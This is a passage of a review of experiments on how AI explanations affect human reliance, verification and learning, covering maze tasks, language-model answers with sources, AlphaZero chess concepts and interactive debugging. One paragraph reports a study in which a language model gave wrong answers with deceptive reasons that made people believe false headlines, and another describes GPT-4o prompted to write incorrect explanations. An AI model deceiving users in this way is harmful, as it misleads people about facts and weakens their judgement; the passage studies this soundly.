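Fok and Weld give another account of why explanations so often fail. They argue that an explanation improves a decision only as far as it lets the user verify whether the AI's answer is correct with less effort than working it out herself. They compare this to computer science problems whose solutions are hard to find but quick to check. For example, it can take a very long time to colour a large network of points with three colours so that no two linked points match, but anyone can check a finished colouring by going through the links.

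The same form of explanation can pass this test on one task and fail it on another. If an AI answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that gives his birthplace, the user can check the answer in seconds. If it labels a film review positive and highlights the praise for the special effects, she still can't be sure the label is right, because the reviewer may end by calling the film terrible. She has to read the whole review, as she would have without the AI.

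A birder is in a similar position if an AI system identifies the Marsh Wren in her photo as a House Wren and cites its brown back and short tail, since the bird in the photo has both. "No dark streaks on the back" would be a more useful explanation, because she could see the streaks and tell that it was wrong.

Explanations can also expose an error without confirming the answer. For example, a lung-cancer model that highlights a mark outside the lung is clearly using bad evidence. Fok and Weld expect this to help less often than XAI researchers hope, because models often make mistakes for reasons that look sensible, and a model with a bad reason may still have the right answer. A user who correctly distrusts the explanation still has to solve the case from scratch.

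On this view, an explanation's faithfulness matters little for a single decision. If the highlighted sentence proves that Einstein was born in Ulm, it makes no difference to the user whether the model used that sentence. Fok and Weld accept that faithful explanations may help people learn over time what a system can do and help developers find faults.

To support their argument, Fok and Weld sorted earlier experiments covering 29 tasks. In 21, people given explained advice did not outperform both the AI and unaided people. In three they outperformed both, but it was unclear whether the explanations had helped. In the remaining five they clearly outperformed both, and Fok and Weld judged that the explanation let people verify the answer every time. This fits their argument closely, but they already knew the results when they made these judgements, and it is easy to see an explanation as checkable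 after it has worked.

#### The maze experiments

Vasconcelos and colleagues directly varied the effort needed to check an AI's advice in five experiments with 731 people recruited online. Participants saw a maze with four possible exits and had to say which one they could reach from the start. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 percent of the time, close to the 83.5 percent that people working alone had achieved in pilot tests. Some participants also saw the AI's path to the exit highlighted on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who followed it carefully could find the mistake.

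They predicted that people would weigh the effort of checking against the effort of the alternatives. In a small maze of 10 by 10 squares, solving the maze takes little more effort than checking the path, so the highlighting should make no difference. In a maze of 50 by 50, solving is hard and checking the path is much easier. As predicted, highlighted paths reduced overreliance in the large mazes and had no clear effect in the small ones. The highlighting also had no clear effect in mazes of 25 by 25, where the researchers had expected a reduction.

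The remaining experiments changed the explanation or the reward:

- Written paths: When the AI gave its path in words ("left, up, right"), people relied on wrong answers more than with highlighting, and about as much as with no explanation. The words contained the same information, but participants had to trace them through the maze step by step.
- Obvious errors: When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, overreliance fell to zero. Only 15 people saw this version.
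- Money: People accepted fewer wrong answers when each correct maze earned them 50 cents than when it earned one cent.
- Value: In the last experiment, people put a higher price on the AI's help when the maze was harder or the explanation easier to follow.

Overreliance in these experiments looks more like a decision not to make an effort than a fixed weakness of human thinking. This fits Beretta and Rinzivillo's idea that people ignore explanations they expect to be useless.

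The mazes are a favourable test of the argument, though. The researchers built the explanations so that every wrong answer came with a visible error, but a real model can give a plausible explanation for a wrong answer. The blue path is even further from what a working system could offer. The researchers could colour the path after the wall because they knew where the mistake was, and an AI that knew this could have avoided it. The experiments show that people use easy checks when they have them, but not how often an explanation of a medical scan or a loan application could provide one.

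*Reassuring, Misleading, Debunking* (2024) gives some support from a more lifelike experiment, in which participants used an AI's identifications to help them decide whether to pick mushrooms. Examples of similar mushrooms improved decisions the most, ahead of Grad-CAM heatmaps and concept explanations, perhaps because people could compare the examples with the mushroom by eye. Results varied from mushroom to mushroom, and each kind of explanation seemed to work best when it gave people a reason to doubt a wrong identification or trust a right one.

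### Explained answers from language models

Language models usually give reasons along with their answers, even when no one asks for them. These reasons are arguments that the answer is correct and need not describe how the model arrived at it, so they differ from most of the explanations that XAI researchers have tested. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) studied how such reasons affect people's use of the answers. Kim was also the first author of the Merlin interviews.

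In an initial study, researchers watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT. When its first answer was wrong, participants ended up agreeing with it in 9 of 13 cases. Those who avoided its mistakes had often checked the sources it cited or noticed that it contradicted itself.

The team then ran an experiment with 308 people, each of whom answered eight questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Participants saw prepared responses from a fictional language model, Theta, which was right on half of the questions. They didn't know how often it was right and received no feedback. Each response came with or without an explanation, and with or without links to sources. In the table, the overall score is the average of participants' accuracy when Theta was right and their accuracy when it was wrong.

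| Response from Theta | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Explanations made people agree with Theta more often, whether it was right or wrong, much as the persuasive explanation did in the 100 cases. Sources made people agree more often with right answers and less often with wrong ones. When people saw only the answer, they agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones, because the team had picked questions that most people get wrong.

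How helpful the explanations look depends heavily on how often the AI is right. If people had behaved the same way with a model that was right 80 percent of the time, explanations would have raised their score from about 58 to 66 percent. Sources would have raised it to 65 percent, and accepting every answer would have scored 80 percent. A researcher who looked only at accuracy could then conclude that explanations had helped people judge the answers, when they had mostly made people more willing to agree.

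Sources fit the checkability argument because users can look up the fact through a link. But 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked were right 37.0 percent of the time, compared with 24.2 percent for those who had links but didn't click. Participants chose whether to click, so some of this difference may reflect how careful they already were. Some participants treated the links as a sign of quality without opening them, and several said that an answer without sources made them suspicious.

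Contradictions also helped people reject wrong answers. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million. People agreed with 69.7 percent of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3 percent when it was consistent. The contradictions appeared in only three questions, so something else about those questions may have contributed to the difference. If language models learn to write more consistent explanations without making fewer mistakes, users will lose one of the few clues they now have that an answer is wrong.

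#### More persuasive reasons, with feedback

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, varied the style of the explanations that accompanied a model's predictions. Their 320 participants predicted either whether a person's income was above a certain level or whether a secondary-school student would pass a course. All saw a prediction from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Some saw only the prediction, and the others also saw a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation.

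None of the explanations changed accuracy significantly. People followed the AI more often with neutral explanations than with the prediction alone, but extremely persuasive explanations did not increase this further, perhaps because people found them unconvincing. An exploratory analysis suggested that much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions. Participants who read the extremely persuasive explanations also took longer to decide, even though timing started only once the whole explanation had appeared.

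Participants in this experiment learned the correct answer after every case, but their accuracy didn't rise, which suggests that feedback alone isn't enough to make explanations useful. The experiment doesn't refute Berger and colleagues, because 20 test cases may be too few to learn from, and average scores can hide improvement towards the end. But feedback can only teach people to use clues about whether the model is right if the explanations contain them, and explanations that justify every answer in the same confident way may contain none.

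#### Logic questions and visual puzzles

One experiment with a language model did find a large benefit from explanations. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave people logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with advice from ChatGPT-5. They chose questions so that the AI was right on 60 percent. People who saw only its answers scored 48.5 percent, while those who also saw its explanations scored 72.5 percent. Explanations written by human experts brought the score to 55.5 percent, and showing the model's probability for each option made no real difference.

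The language model's explanations helped people both accept right answers and correct wrong ones. Agreement with right answers rose from 62.5 to 89.2 percent, and correction of wrong answers rose from 27.5 to 47.5 percent. The group with explanations clearly beat the AI, but Cohen and colleagues had no group that answered the logic questions without AI, so they can't strictly show synergy. Each group also had only 20 people.

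The same team found no such benefit with visual puzzles, in which people chose the missing picture in a grid. In one experiment, participants answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then its explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0 to 49.8 percent after they saw the answer and stayed about the same (48.8 percent) after the explanation. Their confidence rose only after the explanation. In a second experiment, accuracy did not rise significantly when the AI's answer came with a written explanation, a heatmap or a set of probabilities.

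Fok and Weld's argument could plausibly explain the difference. A logic question and its explanation are both text, so a reader can compare each step with the question. To check a written explanation of a visual puzzle, she has to translate the words back into shapes, much as people given written paths had to trace them through a maze. Cohen and colleagues didn't measure the effort of checking, though, and the two kinds of task differ in other ways.

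### Whether participants could have found the right answer

The design of the experiments may partly explain the poor results. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, argue that researchers can call a decision flawed only if the participant had enough information to work out the best one. They examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions. Of the 39 that drew conclusions about people's shortcomings, only 10 had given any group of participants that much information.

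The best decision here is the one with the highest expected score given what the participant knows, even if it turns out to be wrong. For example, someone who takes an umbrella because rain is likely has decided well even if the day stays dry. To decide well, a participant needs to know how the researchers will score her answers and how likely each outcome is. She can get this information from the screen or from what she learned earlier.

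They illustrate this with an invented study of flight bookings, in which an AI predicts whether a flight will be late. In one version, booking a flight earns 0.5 points if it is on time and costs 1 point if it is late. Turning a flight down costs 0.5 points if it would have been on time and earns 0.8 if it would have been late. If $p$ is the chance of a delay, the expected scores are

$$\text{book: } 0.5(1-p) - p = 0.5 - 1.5p, \qquad \text{decline: } -0.5(1-p) + 0.8p = -0.5 + 1.3p$$

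Booking is better only when $p$, the chance of a delay, is below about 0.36. Suppose the AI predicts that a flight will be on time, and such predictions are right 60 percent of the time. The chance of a delay is then 40 percent, so the participant should decline the flight even though the AI is probably right. She can work this out only if someone has told her the scoring rule and how reliable the prediction is. A researcher who counts her refusal as underreliance would be mistaken.

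Suppose nothing on the screen helps the user distinguish the 20 of the 100 cases on which the AI is wrong, and she would do worse than the AI on her own. Her best strategy is to accept every answer, which gives her a score of 80, the most she can expect, but an overreliance of 100 percent. Fok and Weld give a similar example of two identical loan applications for which the AI gives the same advice. If one borrower repays and the other defaults, then by the usual measure the user should have followed the advice once and rejected it once, though she had no way to tell the applications apart. Fok and Weld would judge reliance by whether the user follows the AI when it is more likely than she is to be right.

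Participants in the experiment by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues didn't know that Theta was wrong half the time, and the researchers had told them that it used technology similar to ChatGPT's. Someone who believed that such a system is usually right had good reason to accept most of its answers, so the high rates of agreement with wrong answers don't show that people were careless. The finding that explanations raised agreement with right and wrong answers alike still holds, because each participant saw every type of response.

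The objection is weaker for the mazes, where a participant who made the effort could always find the right exit, than for predictions about whether a defendant will reoffend, which depend on events that neither the record nor the explanation contains. Hullman and colleagues recommend that researchers tell participants how the scoring works and how reliable the AI is, and calculate before the experiment how well an ideal participant could do with and without the explanation. If the ideal score is 80 either way, even perfect use of the explanation wouldn't raise it, so the experiment can't show whether people are bad at using explanations.

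## Experiments on learning a task from an AI's explanations

Fourteen of the 20 Merlin users in the interview study hoped that explanations would teach them to identify birds without the app. Experiments in which people accept or reject advice can't show whether that would happen. Suppose a beginner can identify 55 of 100 wrens alone and 90 with an app that is right 90 percent of the time. She may have learned a lot about wrens or just copied the app's answers, and she would have to be tested without the app to find out which.

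Researchers who want to measure learning test people without the AI, let them practise with its explanations, and then test them without it again. The last test uses new cases so that participants can't rely on remembered answers. A second group practises without explanations, because people also learn from practice alone. If the first group's score rises from 55 to 75 and the second's from 55 to 70, the explanations account for only 5 of the 20 points the first group gained.

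### Telling two birds apart

In 2019, Goyal and colleagues used a short version of this design, without the first test, to see whether their counterfactual explanations could teach. They recruited 26 graduate students in machine learning. In each session of about four minutes, a student learned to tell apart two species labelled only "Alpha" and "Bravo". She sorted nine training photos, with an example of each species beside them, and then five test photos from memory. When she made a mistake in training, the program only marked her answer wrong, showed her a Grad-CAM heatmap, or highlighted the regions that distinguished the two species.

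Students scored 78.8 percent on the test after counterfactual explanations, 74.3 percent after heatmaps and 71.1 percent after no explanation. Guessing would have scored 50 percent. The advantage over no explanation reached a confidence level of 87 percent, below the usual 95, and the advantage over heatmaps reached only 51 percent. The gap was larger among people who knew nothing about machine learning, at 72.4 percent against 61.7, but there were only nine of them. *SCOUT* (2020), which proposed another way of making counterfactual explanations, still described this kind of feedback as "much more effective" than telling learners whether they were right.

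The explanations may have been limited in what they could teach because the two highlighted regions showed the same part of the bird only 20 percent of the time. A learner might have to compare one bird's head with another's legs. *Making Heads or Tails* (2022) tested a method for highlighting the same part of both birds. Learners studied ten pairs of photos, and the experiment included explanations made from random images as a control. The paper concluded that matching parts consistently matters for teaching people.

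Pazzani, Soltani and colleagues (2022), in *Expert-Informed, User-Centric Explanations for Machine Learning*, ran a much larger experiment with 336 undergraduates who were not expert birders. The students learned to tell apart three pairs of similar species, such as Western and Clark's Grebes. They guessed the species in each photo and then saw the right answer. Once they had named nine of the last ten birds correctly, they moved on to the next pair. Some students saw only the right answer, some also saw a heatmap, and others also saw arrows with labels naming the distinguishing features.

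Students with heatmaps needed as many photos as those with no explanation, although the researchers had drawn the heatmaps by hand to highlight exactly the right features. Students with labelled arrows needed fewer. The arrows and heatmaps marked the same places, so the improvement probably came from the labels. Students made each guess before seeing the feedback, so the experiment measured what they could do unaided, but it had no later test of what they remembered.

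Both experiments were far simpler than identifying birds in the field, where a birder has more than two species to choose from. The arrows also came from people, not from a model. The experiments show that a good explanation can speed up learning, which birders already had reason to believe from field guides.

### Deciding from an explanation alone

Learning also depends on what people have to do with an explanation. Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, asked people which of two meals contained more of a nutrient such as fat or fibre. Each question depended on one fact, such as that avocados are a significant source of fat. Participants answered three different questions about each fact. The first tested what they already knew, the second came with help, and the third tested what they had learned.

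The researchers measured improvement as a share of the improvement that was possible. For someone whose proportion of right answers rose from $p_1$ to $p_2$, it is

$$c = \frac{p_2 - p_1}{1 - p_1}$$

A rise from 50 to 75 percent gives 0.5, because the person closed half the gap to a perfect score. (When scores fall, the loss is divided by $p_1$ instead.)

Three experiments, each with 221 to 268 participants, tested three ways of presenting help from a simulated "Meal Assistant". In the first, people saw its recommendation and explanation together. In the second, they chose a meal and then saw both. In the third, they saw only the explanation and had to work out the answer. Every participant also answered some questions without the assistant and was then told whether they were right, sometimes with the relevant fact.

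| Help from the assistant | Improvement with help | Improvement afterwards | Afterwards, if told only right or wrong | Afterwards, if also told the fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation | 0.341 | 0.206 | 0.189 | 0.325 |
| Own choice first, then both | 0.391 | 0.121 | 0.157 | 0.354 |
| Explanation only | 0.422 | 0.342 | 0.138 | 0.320 |

All three kinds of help improved people's choices while they had it. Only the explanation without a recommendation taught them more than being told whether they were right, and it taught them about as much as feedback that included the fact. A replication gave the same result. Someone told only that milk is a significant source of carbohydrates has to apply that fact to the two meals, a step they can skip if they also see the answer.

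The second experiment surprised Gajos and Mamykina, who expected choosing first to produce learning because it reduces overreliance. They suggest that people who have already chosen may think harder about their own knowledge without taking in what the AI adds. Reducing overreliance and teaching the task may therefore need different designs.

The assistant was always right, although participants had been told it sometimes made mistakes. An explanation-only design could do harm if the explanation were false, because people would have no separate answer to compare it with. Participants typically finished in six minutes, so the experiments don't show how long the learning lasted. People who enjoy effortful thinking gained more from the explanation-only design (0.388) than those who don't (0.255).

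### Teaching AlphaZero's chess concepts to grandmasters

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to teach people chess ideas that were not already in books, unlike the facts about avocados and the marks on grebes. AlphaZero is a Google DeepMind program that learned chess without studying human games and plays better than any person. It combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search through possible continuations.

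The team began with positions from AlphaZero's games on which two versions of the program, one slightly stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. These were likely to involve ideas that the program had picked up late in training. For each position, the search yields a line of play that AlphaZero prefers and others that it rates lower. The network turns every position along a line into a long list of numbers, called activations. Schut and colleagues assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction among these numbers, and looked for a vector $v$ that scores the preferred line at least as high as the poorer one at each step $t$:

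$$v^\top z_t^{+} \ge v^\top z_t^{-}$$

Here $z_t^{+}$ and $z_t^{-}$ are the activations on the preferred and the poorer line. As a toy example, suppose the activations are (3, 1) on the preferred line and (1, 1) on the poorer one. The vector (1, 0) gives scores of 3 and 1, so it uses only the number that differs between the lines. The method favours vectors like this, with few non-zero entries, to keep irrelevant information out of the concept. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed.

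Many of the resulting vectors could describe familiar ideas or apply to only one position, so the team filtered them for teachability and novelty. To test teachability, they chose as a student an earlier version of AlphaZero whose best moves for the concept matched the finished program's less than 20 percent of the time. They trained the student on positions that exemplified the concept, then tested it on new ones. As a control, they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, which helped much less. The teachability test removed 97.6 percent of the concepts.

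To test for novelty, the team tried to rebuild each remaining vector from a set of basic directions found in AlphaZero's games, and then from the same number found in grandmasters' games. They kept a vector only if AlphaZero's directions always gave the closer match. This test removed another 27.1 percent, leaving less than 2 percent of the original vectors.

The learners were four grandmasters who held or had held a world championship title. Each worked on three or four concepts, with about four puzzles per concept at each of three stages. They first chose moves alone, then saw the same puzzles with the lines AlphaZero would play, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody gave them a name or a description for any concept.

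| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 13 of 52 puzzles (25 percent) to 24 of 51 (47 percent). Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

One puzzle illustrates the difficulty. The grandmaster put a bishop on a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first attacked with the bishop from another square, which provoked a pawn move, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn move exposes Black's king, so the detour, which seems to waste time, lets White give up the queen several moves later and come out ahead. The same sacrifice would lose if the pawn had not moved. On this concept, the grandmaster improved from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four.

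Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept, and four players are too few to support a much stronger claim. The puzzles may have differed in difficulty, and seeing a few examples of AlphaZero's play may have led the players to look for stranger moves in general. The team doubts that this second effect mattered much, because top players look for hidden ideas anyway. They could have checked by showing some players random positions from AlphaZero's games, as they did with the artificial pupil. A puzzle counted as solved only if the player found AlphaZero's move, so the scores don't measure whether anyone went on to win more games.

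The players chose their own moves before they saw AlphaZero's, as did the people who picked a meal first and learned nothing. Chess players may think harder about the answers they receive. Gajos and Mamykina had warned, when discussing an earlier chess experiment, that people who play chess are usually already engaged in the game.

A possible next step is to teach such concepts through conversation. Been Kim, who also worked on the chess study, is the first author of a position paper that proposes this, *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025). The tutor would be a language model that keeps track of what a player understands, introduces a new word for a concept, sets puzzles just beyond the player's current ability and answers questions. The paper reports no trial of such a tutor, and it acknowledges that the approach relies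 on a cooperative model and is less suited to high-stakes safety work.

### Wrong explanations of correct advice

The grandmasters saw the lines of play AlphaZero actually chose, so they had no separate explanation of its reasons that they could misread. Language models explain their answers in sentences, and a model can give a wrong reason for a right answer. *Don't Be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2025) tested what people learn when this happens. Its 160 participants classified photos of buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. They classified six photos alone, 12 with whatever help their group received, and another six alone, and then described each style in writing.

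The advice came from GPT-4o and was always correct. One group saw only the advice, a second also saw correct explanations, and a third also saw explanations that GPT-4o had been asked to make incorrect. The incorrect explanations mentioned details visible in the photo but attributed them to the wrong style. A control group had no AI help.

| Group (40 people each) | Accuracy during practice | Accuracy alone afterwards | Score for written descriptions |
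|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 60.8% | 51.3% | 57.2% |
| Advice only | 87.9% | 65.4% | 62.4% |
| Advice and correct explanation | 92.5% | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| Advice and wrong explanation | 86.0% | 63.3% | 54.6% |

People who had read wrong explanations described the styles significantly worse than those who had received advice alone. They also scored lower than the control group, but that difference could easily be due to chance. During practice, they followed the advice less often than people who had read correct explanations. They would have had no obvious reason to suspect a problem, because all the advice was correct.

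It is less certain that the wrong explanations damaged people's ability to do the task. The abstract reports impaired "procedural knowledge", meaning the ability to classify buildings unaided. But on the unaided test, the group with wrong explanations did not score significantly below either of the other AI groups, and it had improved by 11.2 percentage points since the first test. Spitzer and colleagues say in their results that the data do not support the hypothesis that wrong explanations impair procedural knowledge.

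Correct explanations added little to learning either. People who saw them improved by 13.7 points between the two unaided tests, and people who saw only the advice improved by 13.8. The advice was always right, so it gave people 12 correctly labelled example photos, which may have been enough to learn from. If the AI had made mistakes, people would have learned less from the labels, and a good explanation might have mattered more.

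Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) studied a language model that gave wrong answers along with deceptive reasons. The reasons made people believe false news headlines more, and true ones less, than wrong answers alone did. Illogical reasons were less convincing. The experiment measured what people believed about the headlines, so it doesn't show whether they became worse at judging other news.

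### Whether people lose skill

All three groups that practiced with AI in the buildings experiment scored much lower once they had to work without it. The group given correct explanations fell from 92.5 to 72.5 percent. Spitzer and colleagues treat these falls as evidence about how well people retain knowledge, and note that the fall was smallest with correct explanations. But the high scores during practice came largely from following an AI that was always right. Without the AI, all three groups still scored higher than on their first test, so none showed a loss of skill.

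Beginners are the wrong people to study for loss of skill, because they have little to lose and a 15-minute session is too short for them to lose it. A proper test would follow people who already do the work well, such as experienced radiologists, for months with and without an AI, and test them alone at intervals.

Some evidence suggests that people take on an AI's faults. Spitzer and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment on medical diagnosis by Vicente and Matute, in which participants picked up the error patterns of a faulty AI. In other cases, people get help with the problem at hand but keep no skill from it. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026), a model of how people check AI output and what they retain, cites a study in which conversations with an AI reduced belief in misinformation but built no lasting ability to spot it.

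### When an AI's reasons are worth learning

A person has little to gain from learning an AI's way of doing a task unless the AI does it better than she does. AlphaZero played better than even world champions. The network that Goyal and colleagues used identified the bird correctly in 79.4 percent of photos across 200 species, so learning from it could help a beginner but might make an expert worse. The comparison has to cover the cases the learner wants to get better at, since a network that is more accurate than she is on average may still be bad at identifying wrens.

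The explanation must also be faithful if she wants to learn the AI's own method. The meal experiments didn't need faithful explanations, because the facts were true whether or not any model had used them. But she can't check a chess idea that no person knows against a book, and an invented reason wouldn't teach her anything that makes AlphaZero strong.

Faithfulness doesn't guarantee a good lesson, though. Pazzani and colleagues trained two networks on the same photos with different random starting weights. Birders use two marks to tell the species from similar ones, but each network relied on only one, so an accurate explanation of either would have left out a mark that a field guide teaches. A faithful explanation of the wolf classifier would teach people only to look for snow. Cortiñas-Lorenzo and Doherty ask how designers could combine explanations with factual knowledge to guard against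 such accidental patterns.

Finally, the learner has to be able to perceive what the AI uses. A birder can look for a pale eyebrow but not for a faint statistical pattern in the pixels, however well it separates two species. AlphaZero's concepts were originally vectors in a layer of up to 16,384 numbers, and the grandmasters could work with them only after Schut and colleagues had found chess positions that expressed them. Even then, the team could describe the ideas only roughly, and one player, after seeing a solution, called it a "very nice idea which is hard to spot".

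## Studies of people who help or correct the system

The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves were learning from a system that played better than they did. In other cases, the user knows something the system doesn't, for instance that the bird in her photo was in shadow, or that a colleague's message is about hockey, not work. She can use this knowledge to give the system a better input, correct its output or reasons, or show it how to do the task.

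To test whether explanations improve the help people give a system, an experiment needs two groups that can give the same help, but only one that sees explanations. Most of the studies below lack this design. Several give one group both an explanation and a new way of responding to it, so a better result could come from either.

### Taking a better photo

Kim and colleagues offered VizWiz, the phone app that let blind people send photos and questions to remote workers, as a model of how to ask users for better inputs. *VizWiz*, by Bigham, Jayant and colleagues, describes the app's first trial, in which 11 blind iPhone users asked 82 questions. Of the photos, 55 (67 percent) showed enough for a worker to answer, nine were too dark and 17 were too blurry.

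The workers often told users what was wrong with a photo. "Too blurry" is about the simplest useful explanation of a failure, because it tells the user what to change. But users waited 170 seconds on average for a first reply when a photo could not support an answer, compared with 106 seconds when it could. In the second version, the phone therefore checked each photo before sending it. It looked for large areas of dark pixels and estimated blur by comparing the photo with others known to be sharp or blurry. If it found a problem, it warned the user, who could retake the photo or send it anyway. Users need that choice because the check can be wrong, for example when it flags a photo of a black sheet as too dark even though the light is good.

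Three of the original users tried this version for a day and asked 15 questions. Correct answers arrived in 27 seconds on average, while first answers in the earlier trial had taken 133 seconds. The team had also begun keeping a pool of workers waiting, which probably explains most of the increase in speed, and the paper doesn't compare the quality of the photos in the two versions. The trials show which problems prompts should address, but not how much the prompts helped.

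An extension called LocateIt added guidance on aim and distance. The user photographs a shelf, a remote helper outlines the object the user wants, and the phone guides the user towards it with sounds. Seven people with low or no vision each looked for three cereal boxes among 15. They picked the right box on the first try in 12 of 21 searches and on the second try in seven more. With a talking barcode scanner, they found the right box every time and about as quickly. The blind participants had trouble judging how far from a box to hold the phone, so even a clear signal was hard to act on.

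Checks for light and blur also catch only faults that would spoil a photo for almost any viewer. A sharp, bright photo of a wren from behind would pass, although one Merlin user had noticed that the app did best with birds seen from the side. Explanations could add the most for requirements like this, which are specific to one model and which the user can't see in the photo.

### Rewording a prompt

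VizWiz users knew that people would answer their questions and phrased them accordingly. One user asked what colour a neck pillow was and sent a photo of two pillows, trusting the worker to recognise the neck pillow. Bigham and colleagues suspected that people who were used to this would find it hard to switch to imperfect automatic systems. A similar problem arises with language models because users can make requests conversationally, so they may try to fix a bad answer as they would with a person who had misheard or wasn't paying attention.

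Suppose a user asks a model for a summary of at most 100 words and gets 140. She assumes the model missed the limit, repeats it in capital letters, and gets 98 words. She concludes that capitals work. But language models usually generate text partly at random, so the original prompt might also have produced 98 words on a second try. She would have to run both versions several times to find out. Few people would bother once they have a summary of the right length, so the idea goes untested and shapes her next prompt.

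Asking the model why it wrote too much may not help, because its answer could be as unfaithful as the reasons Ding and colleagues tested with edited pictures. The pathologists who tested the SMILY search tool had a better method. They changed one thing, ran the search again and compared the results.

### Correcting an email sorter's reasons

A user who corrects an output tells the system that it was wrong but not why. *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of Alice, who moves a message from her colleague Bob to her "sports" folder because it mentions hockey. Her email program might learn that everything from Bob belongs there. She would have to label many more messages before the program could tell that she was filing by topic rather than sender, which could take until after the hockey season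 ended.

In explanatory debugging, the program shows Alice the words it relies on, and she corrects them. Kulesza and colleagues want the explanations to be accurate and complete without overwhelming her. They also want her to see the effect of each correction at once and be able to undo it. They cite earlier research in which people who couldn't see how a system worked still formed ideas about it and often made poor decisions based on them, much like the user with the capital letters. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (2022), an overview of the field, calls explanatory debugging the first framework to explicitly use explanations when people train a model interactively.

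The team's prototype, EluciDebug, looks like an email program and sorts messages into two folders. It uses naive Bayes, a method that estimates from word counts how likely each word is in each folder. For word $w$ and folder $c$,

$$\Pr(w \mid c) = \frac{p_{wc} + F_{wc}}{\sum_v (p_{vc} + F_{vc})}$$

Here $F_{wc}$ is the number of times the word has appeared in the folder, and $p_{wc}$ is an allowance, usually 1, that keeps the probability of unseen words above zero. The sum runs over all the words the program uses. EluciDebug displays each probability as a bar. When a user drags the bar up, the allowance increases, which has the same effect as the word appearing more often in the folder.

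Suppose the program uses ten words, which appear 100 times in total in the hockey folder, and "Stanley", as in the Stanley Cup, accounts for four of those. The word's probability is (1 + 4) / (10 + 100), or about 0.045. If the user raises its allowance from 1 to 11, the probability becomes (11 + 4) / (20 + 100), or 0.125, and a message containing "Stanley" is more likely to go to the hockey folder.

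In the trial, 77 people with little or no programming experience had 30 minutes to make the program sort hockey messages from baseball messages. It began with five labelled messages of each kind and 1,185 unlabelled ones. Forty people used EluciDebug, and 37 used a version without explanations or bars, in which they could only label messages. The F1 score in the table combines the share of messages put in a folder that belong there with the share of messages belonging there that the program found. A perfect score is 1.

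| | Labels only | EluciDebug |
|---|---|---|
| Messages labelled per person | 182 | 47 |
| F1 with the program's selected words | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| F1 with every word in the labelled messages | 0.94 | 0.87 |

EluciDebug users removed most of the program's ten starting words and added an average of 34.5 of their own. Each of their actions improved the score about twice as much as an action by people who could only label messages. But the label-only group was limited to ten words that the program picked. When the researchers recalculated the scores with every word, that group scored higher, because it had labelled almost four times as many messages. Correcting the system's reasons therefore seems most useful when labelled examples are scarce, as they are for Alice. The word controls may even have distracted people from labelling, since three EluciDebug users labelled nothing.

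EluciDebug users also scored 52 percent higher on a test of how such a program makes its predictions. That figure probably overstates the effect of the explanations, because these users could see a list of the program's important words during the test and the others could not. The trial also can't separate the effects of the explanations from those of the controls. A third group that could suggest words without seeing the program's own words would have shown how much the explanations contributed.

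### Penalising a wrong reason

Explanatory interactive learning lets users correct the reasons behind a photo-recognition network's outputs, even though the network has no labelled controls for features such as "branch". Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025), in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, describe it as a loop. The program picks some images, usually ones for which the model's output is uncertain, and shows the output for each with an explanation, such as a heatmap. The user marks anything the model should not have relied on. The program then retrains the model with these marks and picks more images. The method mainly targets outputs that are right for the wrong reason, which a user who checked only the labels would accept.

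Retraining has to count reliance on a marked feature as a kind of error. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez published a method of this sort in 2017, in which they constrained a model's explanations during training. Training works by reducing a quantity called the loss, and a simple loss with such a penalty is

$$L = \sum_n \big(y_n - f(x_n)\big)^2 + \lambda \sum_n \sum_d m_{nd}\left(\frac{\partial f(x_n)}{\partial x_{nd}}\right)^2$$

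The first term grows as the model's score $f(x_n)$ for photo $n$ gets farther from the correct value $y_n$. In the second term, the derivative measures how much a small change in feature $d$ of that photo would change the score. The mark $m_{nd}$ is 1 if the user has ruled the feature out and 0 if she hasn't, and $\lambda$ sets how much her marks count.

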